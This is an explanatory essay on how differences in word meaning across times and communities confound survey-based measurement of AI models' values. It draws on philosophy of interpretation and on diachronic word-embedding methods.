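# Semantic drift and the measurement of AI values across time and communities

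## How one questionnaire can measure different things

Semantic drift is a difference in a word's meaning between two times or two communities, caused by diverging use. Historians and translators have long had to allow for it, and it now also affects attempts to measure the values of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually give a model a questionnaire written for people, turn its answers into scores, and compare them with those of another model or a human population. They assume that the words in the questions mean the same thing on both sides. If they don't, two respondents with identical values can get different scores.

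### The questionnaires

A value questionnaire is a set of short questions or statements, called items, each with a fixed scale of answers. Researchers use it to estimate a latent trait, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as how much someone cares about fairness. To do this, they combine the answers to several items into one number, the value score. Research on language models repeatedly uses three questionnaires.

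Shalom Schwartz based the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) on his theory of ten basic values, including power, hedonism, benevolence and tradition. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Attitudes, by contrast, concern particular actions, objects or situations. Each PVQ item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One hedonism item is "It is important to her to have a good time" (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). The European Social Survey uses the 21-item version, in which the hedonism score comes from two items. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting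 the respondent's average over all 21 items from that score, because some people give high ratings more readily than others. The adjusted score measures how important hedonism is to the respondent relative to their other values.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) covers five areas of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half of the questionnaire, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone acted unfairly" are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Adding up six answers gives a score from 0 to 30 for each area. Critics found a single notion of fairness too simple (Aksoy, 2024, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*), so a later revision, the MFQ-2, splits it into equality (everyone should have equal opportunities and resources) and proportionality (rewards should match contributions).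 On the original item, two people can both give "unfairly" a 5 while one has unequal pay in mind and the other has equal pay for unequal work.

The third instrument is the World Values Survey, for which interviewers question representative samples of people in dozens of countries. Respondents rate a list of actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). One entry is "Violence against other people", and the same list has separate entries for a man beating his wife, parents beating children, terrorism, political violence and the death penalty. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether "violence" also covers those acts, because interviewers are instructed to read every question exactly as written and not to rephrase or clarify it.

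Questions like these measure something closer to attitudes than to values in Schwartz's sense. Schwartz considers it risky to infer basic values from answers to a few such questions, because different values can lead to the same opinion.

### Putting the questions to a model

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, including the 21 PVQ items. Each prompt consisted of the survey question, an instruction to answer with a whole number, and a reminder of what the two ends of the scale mean. A model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently each time, so the researchers asked every question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer.

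Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, worked on a larger scale, with 106 models and 242 World Values Survey items, each set in 625 different contexts. They used the probability of every possible answer instead of a single reply. For one value *k*, their score is

v_k = Σ_q w_qk · Σ_a P(a | q) · φ_k(a)

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model answers item *q* with scale point *a*, and φ_k(a) converts that scale point into an amount of value *k*. The weight w_qk is +1 if the item counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it has no bearing. The weights are the same for every model, so the formula assumes that an item bears on a value in the same way whichever model answers it.

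*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) distinguishes two ways to interpret a model's answers. Researchers can apply an answer key, as with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or compare the answers with those of a human population. Wightman and colleagues used the second approach. For each question, they divided the gap between a person's answer and the model's by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged over all questions. A score of 1 would mean identical answers to every question.

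Some items need rewriting before a model will answer them. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life", among other changes, to reduce refusals. The model and human answers being compared are then responses to slightly different questions.

Zhang and colleagues define an AI system's "values" as the latent and stable preference structure that shows in its subjective judgments across contexts, meaning stable patterns in its answers or choices. As used in this field, the term doesn't imply that the system has feelings or convictions. This definition requires less than Schwartz's, in which values are also beliefs tied to emotion, but it still excludes a pattern that disappears when someone rephrases the question.

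A model can also answer on somebody else's behalf. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) separated three conditions: the original survey question, the same question preceded by "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", and the question in another language. When the question names a country, the model predicts a population's answers instead of giving its own, so a model that predicts Jordanian answers well knows something about Jordan but does not necessarily share Jordanian values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such framings matter, using 101 questions, four models and seven languages. It measured the distance between a model's answers and those of a country's people on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the distance was about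 0.34 with ordinary English questions and almost the same, 0.336, when the model was told that the user came from the country. It fell to 0.313 when the model answered as if it were a person from the country, and to 0.270 when it predicted how such a person would answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results hardly differed across the three framings.

### What researchers compare

Researchers use such scores to compare models of different eras, including historical language models, which are trained on texts from before a chosen date. They also compare successive versions of one product. Wightman and colleagues studied ten models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3 and V4, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages to test whether a model's moral profile changes with the language of the question. The same design works for dialects. Researchers can also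 train models on the writing of different communities and compare the models' answers.

All of these comparisons are open to confounds. A confound is a factor that differs between two groups along with the factor of interest and also affects the result, so the result alone does not show which factor produced it. Schwartz recounts a well-known case from survey research. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short test that classes people as materialist or post-materialist according to what they want their country to put first. "Fighting rising prices" counts as a materialist choice. When other researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices version produced more when inflation was high. So when the original test is used to compare years with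 different inflation rates, the results reflect economic conditions as well as values.

### Seven acts and one word

Word meaning can be a confound in the same way, and it is harder to notice because the wording of the question stays the same. Suppose two respondents, A and B, who may be people or models, would give each of seven acts the same rating on the survey's scale of how justifiable it is, from 1 to 10. They differ only in coverage, the set of acts that each calls "violence".

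| Act | Justifiability (A and B alike) | "Violence" for A | "Violence" for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a spouse | 1 | yes | yes |
| Setting fire to an occupied house | 1 | yes | yes |
| Punching a stranger in an argument | 2 | yes | yes |
| Slapping a child | 2 | yes | yes |
| Insulting a colleague in public | 4 | no | yes |
| Smashing a shop window at a protest | 5 | no | yes |
| Evicting a family that cannot pay rent | 6 | no | yes |

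Now someone asks both of them how justifiable violence is, and each answers with their average rating of the acts they count as violence. A's answer is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5. B's is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 7 = 3.0. B appears twice as tolerant of violence as A, even though they agree about every act on the list.

The size of the gap depends on the assumption that respondents average across acts. If both rated only the least justifiable act they could think of, both would give 1 and there would be no gap. If both rated only the most justifiable one, A would give 2 and B would give 6. Real respondents probably don't follow any of these rules exactly. The argument holds as long as acts at the edge of the word's meaning have some influence on the answer.

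Responses to this item can differ widely between countries. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the raw counts, which are not weighted to be representative. In the American data from 2017, 52.6% of 2,596 respondents chose "never justifiable" (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024), compared with 85.2% of 1,528 in the German data from 2017 and 2018 (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023). Americans may be more tolerant of violence, or more of them may have had self-defence or a fist fight in mind when they heard the English phrase than Germans did when they heard its translation. The percentages are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

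### Other sources of a difference in scores

Besides values and word meaning, three more things can push two scores apart: response bias, prompt wording and sampling noise.

Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one option label, whatever the question says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute most of the variation between models on a personality test to it. They write the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

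x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i the latent trait, b_i the respondent's bias and ε_ij random noise. The factor k_j is +1 for an item where a high answer indicates more of the trait and −1 for an item that runs the other way. Suppose that the scale goes from 1 to 5, so that *m* is 3, and that a respondent has a trait level of 4 and a bias of +1. Leaving noise aside, the answer to an ordinary item is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the answer to a reversed item is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Flipping the reversed answer (3 stays 3) and averaging the two gives 4, the true level. With ordinary items alone, the score would be 5. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no such safeguard: its scoring adds up six answers without reversing any, so a respondent who favours high numbers scores high on all five areas.

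A model that tends to choose the midpoint of a scale can also seem to agree with people more than it does. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed more closely with European respondents (0.745) than Opus 4.6 did (0.703). But Wightman and colleagues note that Opus 4.7 tends to choose the midpoint. A midpoint answer is never very far from anyone's, so some of the apparent gain may come from this tendency.

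Meyer and colleagues' equation has no term for word meaning, so it treats item *j* as the same question for every respondent. If A and B understand the item differently, that difference must be absorbed by one of the existing terms. If it is absorbed by θ, it looks like a difference in values.

Researchers give models different instructions for answering the same questionnaire, and the wording can affect the answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) instructs models taking the PVQ to answer like "an individual reflecting on your current internal state" and also to consider which values are typically associated with their responses. These two requests may not produce the same answers. Even the order of the options can have an effect, so *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents the PVQ with the scale in both directions and averages the two scores. Libovický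 tested such variations on four small open models. With one of them, from Mistral, requesting reasons before the score roughly halved the distance from American respondents (from 0.041 to 0.022, as a mean squared difference) when the model chose its words partly at random. When it always produced the most probable word, the same request doubled the distance, from 0.094 to 0.188. The largest distance between any two countries' populations in the study, Germany's and Iran's, was 0.069.

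Sampling noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt. Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. On a typical question, about five of DeepSeek V4's 20 answers differed from its most common one, so a comparison based on a single run could easily report a difference that the next run would reverse. Asking each question more times reduces this error, but it doesn't remove differences caused by word meaning, since A would still answer 1.5 on every run and B would still answer 3.0.

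## Why answers alone cannot separate meaning from values

Respondents A and B agreed about every act on the list and still scored 1.5 and 3.0 on violence, because the word "violence" covered different acts for each of them. Only a difference in attitude is a difference in values, but real respondents to the same question can also differ in at least three other ways: in what a word covers, in the tone they hear in it and in their factual beliefs.

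### Four differences behind one wording

*Coverage.* In an example from David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Sue says something false without believing it to be false. One speaker says that she lied, because he thinks "lie" refers to any false statement, and another says that she did not. They agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how blameworthy she was. If a survey asked them how justifiable lying is, the first speaker would be thinking of honest mistakes as well as deceptions, and would probably give a more lenient answer.

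*Evaluative tone* is the praise or blame a word carries in addition to what it applies to. Two people may call the same colleagues "ambitious", one as a compliment and the other as a complaint. If both rate how similar they are to an ambitious person described in a questionnaire, the one who uses the word as a complaint will tend to give a lower rating, even if both want promotion equally.

Answers also depend on factual beliefs. The World Values Survey includes a question about the death penalty. Two respondents can understand the phrase identically and both care most about preventing murder, yet answer differently because one believes executions deter murderers and the other doesn't.

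*Attitude.* Suppose both believe executions deter nobody. One still accepts the death penalty because murderers deserve to die, and the other rejects it because the state should never kill. They disagree about what matters, and a value questionnaire is supposed to detect that disagreement. But each respondent gives a single number from 1 to 10, which reflects all four influences.

### The identification argument

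Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value. The argument that questionnaire answers do not identify values has three premises:

1. An answer depends jointly on what the sentence means to the respondent and on what the respondent values.
2. Many different pairs of meaning and values lead to the same answers.
3. The researcher has only the answers.

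The answers therefore determine neither the meaning nor the values unless the researcher makes an assumption about one of them. Factual beliefs are also unknown, which makes the problem harder, but the argument holds even if everyone believes the same facts.

A and B illustrate the first premise. A third respondent, C, illustrates the second. Like A, C uses "violence" only for the four physical acts, but C is more tolerant of them. C gives 2 to beating a spouse, 2 to setting fire to an occupied house, 4 to punching a stranger and 4 to slapping a child. The average is 3.0, the same as B's answer, although C rates each of these acts one or two points higher than B does. The word could cover any of 127 non-empty combinations of the seven acts. An answer of 3.0 rules out none of them, since someone who rated every act 3 would give that answer whatever the word covered.

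Asking more questions is of limited help. An item about aggression adds information about the ratings, but it also adds another word of unknown coverage. Items about particular acts, such as slapping a child, work better if all respondents understand the descriptions the same way. This is a fairly modest assumption, but it is an added one of the kind the conclusion calls for. Researchers can also avoid the third premise by collecting other evidence, such as by asking respondents which acts they call violence, watching what they do, or studying how their community uses the word. The argument therefore rules out comparison only when researchers rely on the scores alone.

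In 1960 W. V. O. Quine described a more radical version of the problem (discussed in detail in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). He imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other rabbits and things that are not rabbits, noting whether the speaker assents. "Rabbit" fits all the responses, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. More responses of this kind therefore cannot show which translation is right.

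Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The identification argument needs only the weaker claim that the answers don't settle the matter. It also deals with an easier kind of difference, because the rival translations of "gavagai" agree about every situation, whereas A and B disagree when someone points to a smashed shop window and asks whether that was violence.

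### The principle of charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson took up the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Someone who sincerely says "Es regnet" does so partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but at first the interpreter knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter solves this by holding one factor steady while studying the other.

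Davidson's interpreter works out what a speaker's words mean by holding assumptions about her beliefs fixed. If it is raining and the speaker says "Es regnet", the interpreter assumes that she has noticed the rain, infers that the sentence means that it is raining, and checks this guess on other occasions. This method relies on the principle of charity, which is to interpret people on the assumption that they are broadly rational and mostly share one's beliefs. The principle allows for some false beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson wanted the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, and sometimes a false belief makes better sense of what a person does.

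Davidson extended the idea to values in a 1984 lecture, which appears in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). He treated meaning, belief and desire as dependent on one another and sketched how an interpreter could in theory work out all three. The interpreter starts out knowing only which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true over others, without understanding any of them. The interpreter first uses patterns in these preferences to find the expression for "not both", and with it negation and the sentences that are true whatever happens.

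Next come degrees of belief, which the interpreter derives with a theory of choice by Richard Jeffrey. In this theory, news that someone was already certain of has a desirability of zero, so for any sentence S

p · d(S) + (1 − p) · d(not-S) = 0

where *p* is the probability that the speaker gives to S and *d* is how desirable she would find its truth. Davidson's example is a person who is equally keen for "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow" to be true. Call that desirability 1 in both cases. If the falsity of the sentence about war has a desirability of −99, then *p* is 0.99, so she thinks peace almost certain. If the falsity of the sentence about the coin has a desirability of only −1/99, then *p* is 0.01. The interpreter can reach these numbers without knowing that one sentence is about war and the other about a coin. Content comes last: if the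 speaker gives a sentence a high probability when, and only when, it is raining nearby, the interpreter supposes that it means that it is raining.

Even this procedure needs charity about values as well as beliefs. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker's values match the interpreter's own in enough cases "to give point to our differences". This is awkward for anyone trying to measure values, because they have to assume part of the result. For example, the Americans and Germans differed by more than 30 percentage points in how often they called violence "never justifiable". A very charitable interpreter would attribute the whole gap to the words, a less charitable one would attribute most of it to values, and Davidson gives no rule for choosing between them.

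He argues that interpreters have no alternative, because they can recognise a particular disagreement only against a background of agreement. He adds that a creature nobody could in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would not have what we mean by thoughts. This is a good reason to assume some agreement, but a researcher still has to decide where to assume it. Psychometricians face the same choice on a smaller scale when they pick anchor items, the questions they assume work the same way in all groups.

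The principle of charity may not be enough to settle an interpretation either. Piers Rawling points out that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, respect the principle and fit the behaviour. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* goes further and argues that interpreters have too little data to reach their goal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson himself accepted some indeterminacy and thought it as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. But that choice is harmless only if people keep to one scale. Similarly, two groups' value scores cannot be compared directly if the items are interpreted differently for each group.

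Language models make interpretation harder still. Davidson's interpreter connects words to things by observing what in the world, such as rain, causes the speaker to assent to a sentence. In an essay on Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by typed conversation, Davidson objected that typed answers don't show whether a machine means anything by its words, because the interpreter cannot see how it interacts with the world. A researcher who gives a model a written questionnaire is in the same position, because each answer is a response to more text.

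*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) likewise denies that ChatGPT's fluent English shows that it attaches the same concepts to words as people do. It mentions an image classifier that used the label "wolf" for snow, because it had learned to recognise the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. Nobody would have noticed the mistake on ordinary wolf photographs. Rane and colleagues regard training on images as well as text as a first step towards shared meanings. Researchers can also compare a model's internal representations with human ones, but a similar structure doesn't guarantee that the model uses concepts as people do.

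### If the word refers to the same thing for everyone

Some philosophers would not accept that A and B mean different things by "violence". Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what a word refers to does not depend only on what is in the speaker's head. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell them apart. In 1979 Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge concluded that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some wider condition that he called "arthritis". On this view, called externalism, A and B may both mean what "violence" means in English, in which case at least one of them is mistaken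 about what it includes.

Externalism changes how we describe the case but does not change the gap between the scores. Chalmers shows why with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and two people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on whether "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal or passing its front, sides and back. Chalmers supposes that both people defer to their community, which uses the phrase in only one sense. They then mean the same thing by it, and one of them is wrong. But they still agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, so their dispute is still about words.

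The identification argument therefore still holds with a small change to its first premise. The answer depends on which acts the respondent *takes* the sentence to cover, whether or not the respondent is right about that.

Externalism is more useful for comparing eras when something in the world fixes what a word refers to. A chemist in 1700 and one today can refer to the same metal when they say "gold", even if they would accept different samples as gold. "Violence" has no chemical composition to fix its reference, and people in 1700 could not defer to today's experts. Some moral realists believe that words such as "right" refer to natural properties in roughly the way "gold" does. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment in the early 1990s to argue against this view.

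Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet, Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. On Earth, the consequences of actions guide how people use the word, while on Twin Earth, duties that hold whatever the consequences guide its use. If the word referred to whatever property guides its use, the two peoples would be talking about different things and could not contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons expect readers to find this implausible, because the two peoples seem to disagree about what is right.

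If they are correct, then for a word as general as "right", a difference in coverage is a difference in values, and a researcher who corrected for it would be making a mistake. The survey item about violence contains one such general word, "justifiable", and a more descriptive one, "violence". Moral Twin Earth is a reason not to correct for differences over "justifiable", but it is not a reason to think that A and B disagree morally, since they give every act the same rating. The thought experiment also rests on an intuition about an invented case, and the principle of charity counts against that intuition, because the more acts the Twin Earth word classified differently from ours, the weaker the grounds for translating it as "right".

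### Barring the disputed word

Chalmers proposes a test, the method of elimination, for whether a dispute is about words. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where resolving that disagreement would at least partly settle the original dispute. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

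Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, the only question left without the word "planet" may be how astronomers should use it.

When the test is applied to A and B, they can go through all seven acts without the word "violence" and find no disagreement. B and C, who both answered 3.0, disagree about beating a spouse, arson, punching and slapping. Chalmers calls this kind of case verbal agreement, where both sides accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. Researchers using a questionnaire are especially likely to miss it, because they rarely look for an explanation when two scores match.

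The test has an exception that matters for research on values. If a language's only moral word were "good", people barred from using it could still disagree about morality but couldn't say so. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks that in English it happens only with words for especially basic concepts. So researchers can safely bar "violence" and keep "justifiable". If they barred "justifiable", "right", "acceptable" and every similar word, the parties' failure to state a disagreement would not show that they agreed.

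Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb because it relies on the parties understanding the remaining words in the same way. If they might not, one can repeat the method with the next doubtful word, but one must eventually assume a shared vocabulary. The method avoids the identification argument by requiring more answers than the original question supplied. Some questionnaires apply the same idea by describing acts without naming the disputed value.

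### Words whose coverage is part of the values

For words such as "cruel" and "harm", there is a serious case against treating coverage as a nuisance that researchers should remove. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such words thick because they describe an act and evaluate it at once, whereas thin words such as "wrong" only evaluate. Suppose people in one community call it cruel to beat a dog, while people in another use "cruel" only for the treatment of human beings. The first community uses the word more widely because its members think a dog's pain matters.

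If a survey asks whether cruelty is ever justifiable, both communities may answer "never". A researcher who notices the difference in coverage might correct for it by comparing only the acts that both communities call cruel. This would remove beating the dog from the comparison, and with it the moral difference between the communities. The same correction would work for A and B, since both average 1.5 on the four acts they share. The two cases differ in how people judge the acts that only one side includes. A and B both give evicting a family a 6, although only B calls it violence. But the communities in the cruelty survey judge beating a dog differently, which is why only one of them calls it cruel.

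Changes over time raise the same question. If "harm" now covers more than it did a few decades ago, as research on "concept creep" suggests, people may have kept their standards and changed their vocabulary, or they may have begun to care about injuries they used to ignore. The new usage could also affect their attitudes. Chalmers notes that counting an act as torture can make a grave difference to how a community feels about it. If a government persuades the public that an interrogation technique isn't torture, opposition may fall even though nobody has learned anything new about the technique. The change in what people call torture is then a cause of the change in attitude, and removing the change in usage from the data would hide that cause.

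Asking about the dog directly would reveal the difference between the two communities, but John McDowell's work suggests a limit to this remedy. He argued that an outsider who did not grasp a community's evaluative point of view could not predict how its members would apply a thick word to new cases, because the acts it covers may have nothing in common except the value the members see in them. If so, no list of neutrally described acts fully captures "cruel". Simon Blackburn and others reply that people can still separate the description from the attitude, however untidy the description is. A researcher can compare ratings of a fixed list of acts without settling this debate, but the debate matters if the researcher wants to generalise from the list to cruelty as such.

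Davidson had a different reason for looking beyond evaluative words. He thought we learn relatively little about values from them, because people can express approval with almost any sentence. Two friends with similar tastes who are shopping for a car show what they want by mentioning the compression ratio or the drum brakes, without saying "good". In his view, what people want to be true is more basic evidence, and a questionnaire made up of value words may not be the best way to collect it.

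### Inferring concepts and values together

Behaviour avoids the words of a questionnaire, but it has an identification problem of its own. In an earlier paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analysed it mathematically. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out the person's reward function, a numerical description of what the person is trying to achieve. Rewards stand in for values. The usual method applies Bayes' rule:

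P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) · P(R)

Here ζ is the observed path, R a possible reward function and T the task's dynamics, the rules for what each action leads to. The method assumes that the person plans with the true T. Rane and colleagues point out that people often plan with a simplified picture of the situation, a "construal", which they write T̃. If a pedestrian stands in a bike lane because she doesn't know what it is, an observer who assumes that she does know may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

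Their alternative is to infer both unknowns together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They also give an upper limit on how much performance a program can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is γ|R|max/(1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between T and T̃, where |R|max is the largest possible reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases γ/(1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. The limit describes the worst case, and the usual size of the loss can't be calculated from it.

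To test whether such errors occur, Rane and colleagues simulated a person, Alice, who walks through a small maze to one of two goals, pink or yellow. Some blocks in her way have notches she can walk through, but she may not notice them. In the hardest scenario, Alice prefers pink and doesn't notice the notches. She can reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so she goes to yellow in the other two. The standard method gave a confident but wrong result, that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly identified her preference for pink. When Alice did notice the notches, the two methods performed equally well.

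The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest scenario, 70% of them identified Alice's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's judgements correlated more closely with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), though four scenarios are very few for a correlation.

A "concept" in this experiment is a belief about how the maze works, not the meaning of a word, so the result is not direct evidence about semantic drift. But the inference has the same structure, with a set of answers in place of the path and what a word covers in place of the construal. The joint method succeeded under favourable conditions. It had to consider only whether Alice understood notches, and the researchers knew in advance that notches were what mattered. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and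 that such a simple model would not be enough to handle them.

The method also needed the one maze in which Alice could reach pink without a notch. In the other two, if she had overlooked the notches, she would have gone to yellow whichever goal she preferred, and the program could have inferred her preference only from its prior assumptions. A questionnaire similarly needs an item whose answers distinguish a difference in coverage from a difference in values. "How justifiable is slapping a child?" is such an item for B and C, because B answers 2 and C answers 4, whereas both answer 3 to "How justifiable is violence?"

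## Measuring changes in word use with embeddings

Questionnaire answers alone do not show what a respondent means by a word, but texts from the respondent's community can provide evidence. For past centuries, texts are often the only evidence left. Linguists and computer scientists measure changes in word use with embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear around it. A diachronic embedding contains a separate set of vectors for each period, made comparable across periods. The same methods can compare two communities that write at the same time.

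### From neighbouring words to vectors

Embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) compared three ways of turning contexts into vectors.

The simplest way is to count. For each word *w*, a program counts how often every other word *c* appears within four words of it on either side. Common words such as "the" appear near everything, so the program compares each count with what chance would produce:

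PPMI(w, c) = max{ log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c)) ] − α, 0 }

PPMI stands for positive pointwise mutual information. Here p(w, c) is the proportion of all word pairs in the text that consist of *w* and *c*, p(w) and p(c) are the proportions that contain each word, and α is a smoothing constant. Suppose a text has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 contain "violence" and 200 contain "police". We would expect 2 pairs to contain both words by chance. If 16 do, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 (ignoring α). If "violence" and "teaspoon" occur together less often than expected by chance, the logarithm is negative and the formula replaces it with 0. The vector for "violence" is the list of these values, one for each context word.

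Such a vector has thousands of entries, most of them 0. The second method shortens it to 300 numbers with singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique that keeps as much of the table's overall pattern as possible. The third, skip-gram with negative sampling, is better known by the name of the program word2vec. It starts by giving each word a random vector **w** and a second random vector **c** for its role as context, and then adjusts them until they predict which words occur together:

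p(c | w) ∝ exp(**w** · **c**)

The product **w** · **c** is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The program increases the product for each pair in the text and reduces it for a few words drawn at random.

With all three methods, researchers compare words by the angle between their vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

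### Putting two periods in the same coordinates

Researchers cannot directly compare a word's vector from the 1850s with its vector from the 1990s. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) explains that training fixes only the angles between the vectors, and rotating the whole set leaves those angles unchanged. Because word2vec starts from random numbers, two runs on the same text produce completely different vectors with roughly the same similarities between them. A word that has not changed can therefore appear to have moved a long way.

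Hamilton and colleagues solve this with orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one period's vectors as close as possible to the next period's:

R = argmin ‖Q W₁ − W₂‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

W₁ and W₂ are matrices whose columns are the word vectors from the earlier and later periods. The condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections, which preserve the similarities between words within a period. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the singular value decomposition of W₂W₁ᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the closed-form solution is R = UVᵀ.

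An invented two-dimensional example shows how embeddings measure changes in word use. "Broadcast" used to mean scattering seed and now mostly means transmitting by radio or television.

| Word | Early vector | Late vector | Distance before alignment | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| soil | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| newspaper | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
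| broadcast | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 1.84 | 0.46 |

"Seed", "soil" and "newspaper" have the same similarities to one another in both periods (0.8 for "seed" and "soil", for instance), but before alignment each seems to have moved by a distance of 1. Their late vectors are their early vectors rotated by a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x). Applying the same rotation to the early vector for "broadcast" gives (−0.28, 0.96). The distance from there to its late vector is 0.46, which is the word's real movement away from "seed" and towards "newspaper".

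The last column uses a rotation fitted to the three stable words. Researchers don't normally know which words are stable, so they fit the rotation to the whole vocabulary. In the example, fitting it to all four words gives a rotation of about 103 degrees instead of 90. The distance for "broadcast" then falls to 0.28, and each of the other three words seems to have moved by 0.03. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands, one word has almost no effect on the rotation, but if much of the vocabulary drifts in the same direction, the alignment hides part of the drift. The method therefore depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same, much as a questionnaire depends on its anchor items.

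There are ways to avoid alignment. PPMI vectors don't need it, because each entry belongs to a particular context word, but they performed worse when Hamilton and colleagues tested all three methods on 28 historical changes that earlier scholars had documented. On the largest English corpus, word2vec got the direction of every change right, SVD 93% and PPMI 77%. Another option is to train all periods together. Rudolph and Blei (2017), in *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution*, use a model in which each word's vector starts from its value in the previous period and takes a small random step:

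ρ(t) ~ N(ρ(t−1), λ⁻¹I)

A larger λ means smaller expected steps. The context vectors are the same in all periods, which keeps the coordinates fixed. This also lets the model estimate a vector for a period in which a word hardly occurs, by interpolating between the word's vectors in neighbouring periods.

### Scores for drift

The most common drift score is the one in the table, the cosine distance between a word's aligned vectors. *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016), by the same researchers, calls this the global measure and adds a local one based only on a word's nearest neighbours. The researchers combine the word's 25 nearest neighbours from each of the two periods into one list, then compute the word's similarity to each word on that list in each period. The local score is the cosine distance between the two resulting lists of similarities.

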